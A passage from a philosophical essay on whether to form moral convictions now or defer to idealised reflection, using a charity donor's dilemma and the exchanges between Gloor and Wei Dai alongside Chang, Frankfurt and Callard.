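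As *Population ethics without axiology* also notes, a focus on people's interests and goals gives the clearest guidance when the population is fixed. Two of the donor's idealised selves who shared that focus would probably agree on whether to treat a blind child, but could easily disagree on whether to make it possible for another child to exist.

Parfit was more optimistic, and later argued that utilitarianism, Kantianism and contractualism are three ways of climbing the same mountain. Gloor sees some truth in this but thinks the agreement doesn't reach far enough to settle questions like the donor's. He also notes that Parfit's high hopes from 1984 had not come true by 2022. That is disappointing, but 38 years is short compared with the period of reflection these philosophers have in mind.

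Gloor raises three objections to treating expert agreement, if it occurred, as evidence for moral realism. Small changes in who counts as a sophisticated reasoner might affect whether the experts agree. They might agree only because they happen to share subjective values. And what seems self-evident changes over time, so experts born in the seventeenth century might have agreed on something else.

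Gloor still thinks that agreement among experts would be surprising and important, and could change his mind. He would be most impressed if it didn't depend on exactly how we chose the experts or the conditions for reflection. He thinks many people in earlier centuries were not trying to be impartial and so were answering a different question. This reply is reasonable, but it makes agreement easier to find, since it leaves out people who reject impartiality. The donor's brother might be one of them if he thinks he should help his own neighbours first. He and the donor would then disagree about impartiality, which Gloor treats as part of the subject.

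None of these points shows that the donor's own idealised selves would disagree with one another. Gloor has the impression that few people are completely undecided about population ethics, even though experts find it contentious. If that is right, most people have a leaning strong enough to act on. Their idealised selves might keep that leaning, but they might not if it came from the first persuasive book the person read.

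### Where agreement is more likely

The donor can be fairly optimistic about disagreements that depend on facts. If one version of her favours the blindness charity only because that version believes a treatment costs fifty dollars, and another knows it costs five hundred, better information should lead them to agree. The same holds for her brother, and it should hold across different procedures as long as each gets the facts right.

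Agreement is also likely where someone already has strong motives favouring one answer. All the donor's selves begin with a deep concern for other people, which only something like an unusual book or a bliss machine would remove. Her brother shares some of that concern, though he may weigh it differently against his loyalty to his neighbours. She has less reason to expect agreement about how much people should sacrifice for strangers, because both of them may treat their answers as ideals and refuse to adjust them.

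Population ethics is one of the subjects on which idealised selves are least likely to agree. The principles conflict, the arguments for them seem fairly evenly matched, and we cannot choose between them by looking at the experiences of the people affected. If the donor's idealised selves kept roughly her present abilities and a record of their original judgements, she might reasonably expect more of them to agree than if they spent centuries apart in redesigned minds. Even then, she could hardly be confident that they would all support the same charity.

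She can't read two books for the first time in both orders, but she could ask twenty undecided friends to read them. She would toss a coin for each friend to decide which author to read first, then ask for their views a month after they had finished both. If those who began with Neutrality mostly accepted it, and those who began with Addition mostly accepted that, she would have reason to suspect that her own leaning depended on which she read first. If nearly all of them reached the same view, she would have some evidence that the arguments were less evenly matched than they had looked, though her friends would have ordinary human limits and only a month to reflect.

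## Forming convictions now or waiting for reflection

Suppose the donor runs the test on her twenty friends, and most of them accept whichever principle they read about first. She would then have reason to doubt that ten years of reading would uncover an answer she already has. She has treated her leaning in population ethics as a first estimate of that answer. But when parents are choosing a name for their baby, the fact that they both like "Ruth" helps settle the choice. If the donor's values are partly like that, she could wait a long time to discover an answer that she has to decide for herself.

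### Asking oneself what one would choose

Carlsmith calls these two attitudes passive and active. He takes the terms from the philosopher Ruth Chang but warns that he may not use them exactly as she does. Someone passive about ethics tries to make every choice match a standard outside the choice itself, such as independent moral facts or the wishes of an idealised self, while someone active makes at least some choices that help set the standard.

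Carlsmith thinks that a purely passive idealising subjectivist can end up going in a circle. Take the rule that people should do whatever they would do if they were fully informed. Suppose the donor becomes fully informed and asks which charity she should support. Under the rule, she should support the one she would support if she were fully informed. She already is, so she asks what she would do, and answers that she would try to do what she should. This returns her to her first question, and she has no more facts to look up.

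She can escape by choosing, since the rule makes whatever she chooses right. But Carlsmith argues that someone who has only ever tried to conform to a standard may not know how to choose this way. The circle doesn't arise on every version of the theory. If value depends on informed desires, the donor might notice that she wants to prevent blindness without first asking what she should want. So the example is mainly a problem for versions that rely on decisions or judgements, and for people whose desires still conflict when they know everything.

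A choice that can't be wrong may seem as arbitrary as picking one of two identical bales of hay. Carlsmith replies that people aren't indifferent about the choices he has in mind, but admits he has no worked-out account of them. A reader of his essay thought calling such choices infallible was as odd as calling someone's taste in food infallible. Carlsmith partly agreed, but said that if he had to choose between the happy puppies and galaxy Joe's world, he would hope he wasn't making a giant mistake.

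This hope makes sense if an active choice still has to fit with the other things a person cares about. Parents can regret choosing a name that other children mock, because they also wanted their child to be happy at school. The donor could likewise choose a view of population ethics and later find that it conflicts with her concern for others.

### Commitments that create reasons

Philosophers usually think that being rational means recognising reasons and responding to them. Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, explores the alternative that rational people also create reasons. Her view is easiest to see in close relationships, which she discusses in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* (2013). Someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport has a reason to do it because of an existing norm that people should keep their promises. Chang thinks that someone who commits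 herself to a person she loves, by contrast, makes that person's interests into special reasons for her by willing them to be reasons, without relying on an existing norm.

Chang calls her view hybrid voluntarism. It is hybrid because people also have reasons that don't depend on their will. She argues in *Grounding practical normativity* that this combination avoids the main problems of the three leading theories that trace all reasons to a single source. It also helps with a puzzle from *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009). People are sometimes practically certain that two options aren't equally good and that neither is better. Yet they can rationally keep deliberating and conclude that one is better, even though their earlier judgement wasn't mistaken. If people can create reasons, the donor could finish her ten years with the arguments unresolved, commit herself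 to people who are going blind, and then have most reason to support the charity that helps them.

She isn't in that position yet. She is undecided partly because she hasn't read the books, and a commitment made now might only hide her ignorance. She can hardly tell by introspection whether her values are under-defined, so she will find it hard to know when the existing reasons have run out.

The slaveholder might also claim to have created a reason by committing himself to his way of life. Chang could answer that he already had decisive reasons against living that way. But an idealising subjectivist can give this answer only if those reasons come from the slaveholder's own idealised attitudes. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang accepts that a power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious, and she argues that social practices, moral principles, human interests and values don't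 adequately explain it. A critic could conclude that people have no such power. Even without such a power, the donor's commitment would change what she does and notices, and so what she later comes to care about.

### Wholeheartedness and aspiration

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt was interested in a kind of commitment that people can't produce at will. In his essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), a person is wholehearted if she isn't divided about where she stands, though she may still have desires that conflict with her stance. Harriet, for example, could want her co-worker to fail and still wholeheartedly oppose that desire.

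Frankfurt compares making up one's mind to checking a sum. Someone could check the answer, then check the check, and so on forever, but he can stop without being arbitrary if he is confident that further checks would give the same answer, or if another check wouldn't be worth the effort. This is a sensible way to end the regress of checks that troubles Carlsmith, though the answer to a sum doesn't depend on where the checking stops.

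Wholeheartedness also doesn't guarantee good values, as Frankfurt accepted. The donor can act wholeheartedly on her concern for others, but she can't become wholehearted about population ethics by announcing that she is.

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. One example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. For now she finds it dull, and she may have to promise herself a reward for listening to the end. She can't yet say what is good about the music, but she isn't listening only for the reward. She thinks her present grasp of the value is poor and expects to understand it better if she keeps going.

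The donor could approach future people in this way. She might give a little to the charity that reduces extinction risk, talk to people who work there, and see whether she comes to share their concern. This is a middle course between waiting for an idealised self to tell her what to value and declaring her values today. But an aspirant has to pick a direction before she fully understands where it leads, and someone could aspire to become an egoist. Spending a year among people who worry about extinction is also not a neutral test of whether to worry about it.

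### Whether reflection needs convictions to begin and end

Gloor defends early convictions on more practical grounds. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he asks whether a person discovers her idealised values or creates them, and concludes that the truth is somewhere in between. Much of what the donor would learn about the options would be discovery, but he doubts that reflection reliably ends unless people bring some convictions to it.

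He adds that the donor needs convictions even to begin reflecting, because she has to decide whether to reflect alone, which books to read first and how far to alter her mind. If she is qualified to make those decisions, he asks, why shouldn't she settle some moral questions just as early? She probably has better-trained intuitions about suffering than about how to design a series of simulated lives. Putting the moral questions off is also a commitment, because it means trusting the procedure over her own moral judgement.

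Gloor is right that nobody can start from nothing, but some early commitments are safer than others. A juror has to assume that witnesses are worth hearing, but that doesn't entitle her to begin with a verdict. People who disagree about ends can often share a commitment about method. For example, a supporter of Neutrality and a supporter of Addition can agree to read each other's favourite book. A method can also include ways to correct it. If the donor notices that solitude is making her strange, she can invite some friends. A conviction about ends is riskier because she would be guarding it against some of the influences that might correct it.

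The argument is stronger when the method of reflection largely determines the result. Suppose the donor learns that ten years in the library would lead her to favour the extinction charity, and ten years in an eye hospital the other one. Choosing where to reflect would then be much like choosing a charity, and she might as well think about the charities directly. If both places would lead her to the same view, she could choose either without first taking a view on population ethics.

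### Dai's objection and Gloor's candidates

In the comments on Gloor's essay, Wei Dai doubted that he should form any moral convictions yet. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography. According to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, he has also long contributed to decision theory and to metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy. He said he was still very confused about several subjects that bear on morality. One was what consciousness is. Another was whether some possible worlds, or some copies of a person, exist to a greater degree than others, as they would if each had its own amount of what he called "measure" or "reality fluid". He asked how it could be right or safe to form moral convictions in this state.

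Dai also thought that technology might one day make him more intelligent. He could then think of many new arguments and counterarguments, and understand the existing ones better. He was reluctant to form convictions until that happened, or until he had almost lost hope that it would. He asked Gloor how anyone could safely form convictions when a persuasive argument might turn up tomorrow.

Confusion about consciousness is a reason to postpone only the questions that depend on it, whereas the prospect of greater intelligence could be a reason to postpone nearly everything. The worry about persuasive arguments is weaker, since Gloor doesn't expect convictions to last under all circumstances.

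Gloor agreed that people like Dai and himself should defer on consciousness and measure, particularly as those questions didn't seem urgent. But he thought that many other questions were independent of them, and that some people could already understand these well enough to form convictions. He offered four candidates:

- Whether to live for oneself, for others, or for some mixture of the two.
- Whether to reason about morality as a realist would or as an anti-realist would.
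- Some broad features of population ethics, such as whether preventing suffering should come first.
- The decision theory behind ECL, a proposal on which people should cooperate with others who share their way of thinking in distant parts of the universe, even though they will never meet.

If a person accepted the last of these, settling her own values would be less urgent. She would do best to work on whatever she was comparatively good at, among projects that cooperative people with various values consider worthwhile.

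Gloor's reasons for the other candidates vary in strength. He says that people can't postpone metaethics because they need some way of reasoning about values before they can reflect on them. That may force them to adopt a working assumption, but a person can use an assumption without being convinced of it. On population ethics, he argues that no new consideration is likely to bring all careful reasoners to the same view. Even if he is right, a new consideration might still change the donor's mind, and she only needs to settle her own view. His case about altruism and self-interest is stronger, because people have to live in some way or other, and the choice is hard for reasons that have little to do with complicated philosophy or future technology.

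### The exchange in 2025

Dai and Gloor resumed the argument in late 2025, in the comments on *Reminder*, a LessWrong post that called morality an unsolved problem. Dai shared an unfinished draft, *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, which asks what it would mean for an AI to share a person's values. He thinks that competition for status drives much of human morality, and that it can exaggerate an accident of history to an absurd degree while the people involved feel they are making moral progress. His example was respect for parents in China, which he says grew more extreme until people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent.

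Another commenter replied that people believed the flesh would certainly cure the parent, so the practice was much like donating an organ. If so, the mistake may have been mostly medical. But Dai's general point is still a problem for anyone who relies on convictions. Someone who formed her convictions in a group that rewards them can't tell from their strength whether she would have formed them without the rewards.

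Dai thinks people should be uncertain about metaethics because every solution is controversial. Gloor answered that no stance is neutral, and that people's reasoning won't end unless they commit to some basic assumptions about how to reason. He already trusts his moral intuitions more than he trusts the safety of an AI-assisted reflection procedure. He still thinks people can make philosophical mistakes, and his example is a fourteen-year-old who adopts Ayn Rand's philosophy after reading one of her books.

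Dai then asked whether Gloor would advise someone with an IQ of 100, or someone who lived a thousand years ago, to lock in their assumptions about how to reason. If not, why shouldn't Gloor wait until his own IQ was 200, or until another thousand years had passed? People might have much better tools by then. For example, they might be able to find out what they would conclude after thinking for a hundred years under certain assumptions, and use the answer to decide whether to adopt them.

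The comparison with the past works better for some questions than for others. A farmer in 1025 would have been wise not to commit himself to his neighbours' opinions about slavery. But he already had good reason to feed a starving child, and both of them would have died long before anyone finished working out the moral philosophy.

Gloor raised the possibility that he might reach an IQ of 200, see many more considerations, and still not know what to make of them, in which case he would have waited for nothing. He thought he would have lost a lot by waiting. He said that wanting to reduce suffering got him up in the morning, and that he would have come up with far fewer useful ideas if he had stayed uncertain. This is one person's account of his own motivation, and Dai has evidently managed to work hard on these questions while remaining uncertain. But waiting has a real disadvantage for people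 who think as Gloor does.

Gloor also asked whether Dai had tried to imagine being someone with strong attachments to certain values. For such a person, he said, forming a conviction may feel more like discovering who she is than making a careful choice. She discovers where she already stands, as in Frankfurt's account, not what some wiser self would conclude, so this need not conflict with Gloor's claim that people partly create their values.

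In return, Dai asked how Gloor would persuade someone with equally strong but opposite intuitions about metaethics to be less certain. If metaethics has one true answer for everybody, it would be strange for both of them to be sure of their opposing views. Gloor thinks morality is under-defined, so he can say that two people may reasonably commit to different values. He can't so easily say the same about metaethics, where he confidently rejects the realist idea that some moral facts can't be explained in other terms. Dai's question is therefore a stronger challenge to Gloor's anti-realism than to his commitment to reducing suffering.

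Gloor had also found it somewhat reassuring that hardly anyone had criticised his main arguments in detail. Dai said he saw little value in arguing against particular positions that few people held, since he would probably not change anyone's mind. Another commenter thought the whole community might share blind spots inherited from its founders. Gloor then made the weaker claim that people who call him overconfident are no better justified than he is.

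### When to decide now

Dai and Gloor disagree less about particular questions than about the general policy, so the questions are worth considering separately. The case for deciding a question now depends on what would be lost by waiting, whether the person could undo the decision, how well she understands the alternatives, and whether anything she might learn later would help.

Anyone deciding whether to wait has to weigh the good lost by waiting against what they would learn. Suppose one of the donor's two charities would do 10 units of good according to her idealised values, and the other would do 4. She thinks she has a 60% chance of picking the better one now, and that ten years of study would raise this to 85%. The expected good from giving now is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 units. The expected good from giving later is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 = 9.1 units, provided that the money still does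 as much good. If the delay wastes a tenth of that good, giving later still does more, at about 8.2 units. If it wastes a quarter, because people go blind in the meantime, giving later does only about 6.8 units and she should give now. If she would learn nothing from study, she should give now even if waiting would lose very little good.

She can give this year's money based on her leaning, without forming a conviction first, and keep reading. She can't get the money back, but she can send next year's somewhere else. Gloor's point about motivation matters more for a career decision, since few people could spend ten years on difficult work they only lean towards. Even then, she could set a date to reconsider and ask a friend who disagrees with her to hold her to it.

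People can overestimate or underestimate how well they understand the alternatives. Rand's teenage convert has met too few other philosophies to know what he is rejecting, and would be unlikely to pass an ideological Turing test. Gloor describes the opposite error, in which someone assumes she is far from understanding the options because she never practises forming her own views, and then concludes that it is too early to form any. The donor could avoid this by writing down her best answer now, even if she doesn't act on it.

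It is also easy to be too hopeful about what one will learn. Dai has written that solving these problems seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy that includes an account of the right way to reflect, convincing enough for everyone to accept. Nobody knows whether or when that will happen. It would be worth waiting for if waiting had no downside, but it is a poor reason to leave a decision open for a whole lifetime.

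The choice between altruism and self-interest is a good one to make early. A person who puts it off will still spend her years on something, usually on herself, and she won't get them back. Gloor accepts that some arguments might surprise her, such as Peter Singer's about the drowning child or Derek Parfit's about personal identity. If she is rich, she might also be surprised to learn how hard other people's lives are. But she can look into all of this now, and she can reverse most of what she would do as a result. She could stop giving away a tenth of her income, though she couldn't take back a donated kidney. A more intelligent version of her might think of an argument that nobody has made yet, but that possibility alone is a weak reason to spend decades uncommitted. None of this is a reason to choose altruism over self-interest, since someone who knew the arguments well and decided to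 live mainly for himself would meet the same conditions.

With consciousness, most of the conditions favour waiting. Few people can claim to understand the options, and future research might show that the present ones rest on confused categories. Gloor is right that nobody urgently needs a complete theory, but some decisions that depend on the answer have to be made before we have one. A cook who doesn't know whether lobsters feel pain still has to decide how to treat them. He can stun a lobster before boiling it, which takes little effort and could spare it a great deal of pain. If he instead formed the conviction that lobsters feel nothing, he would save a little time, but he would be less likely to listen if someone discovered that they do feel pain.
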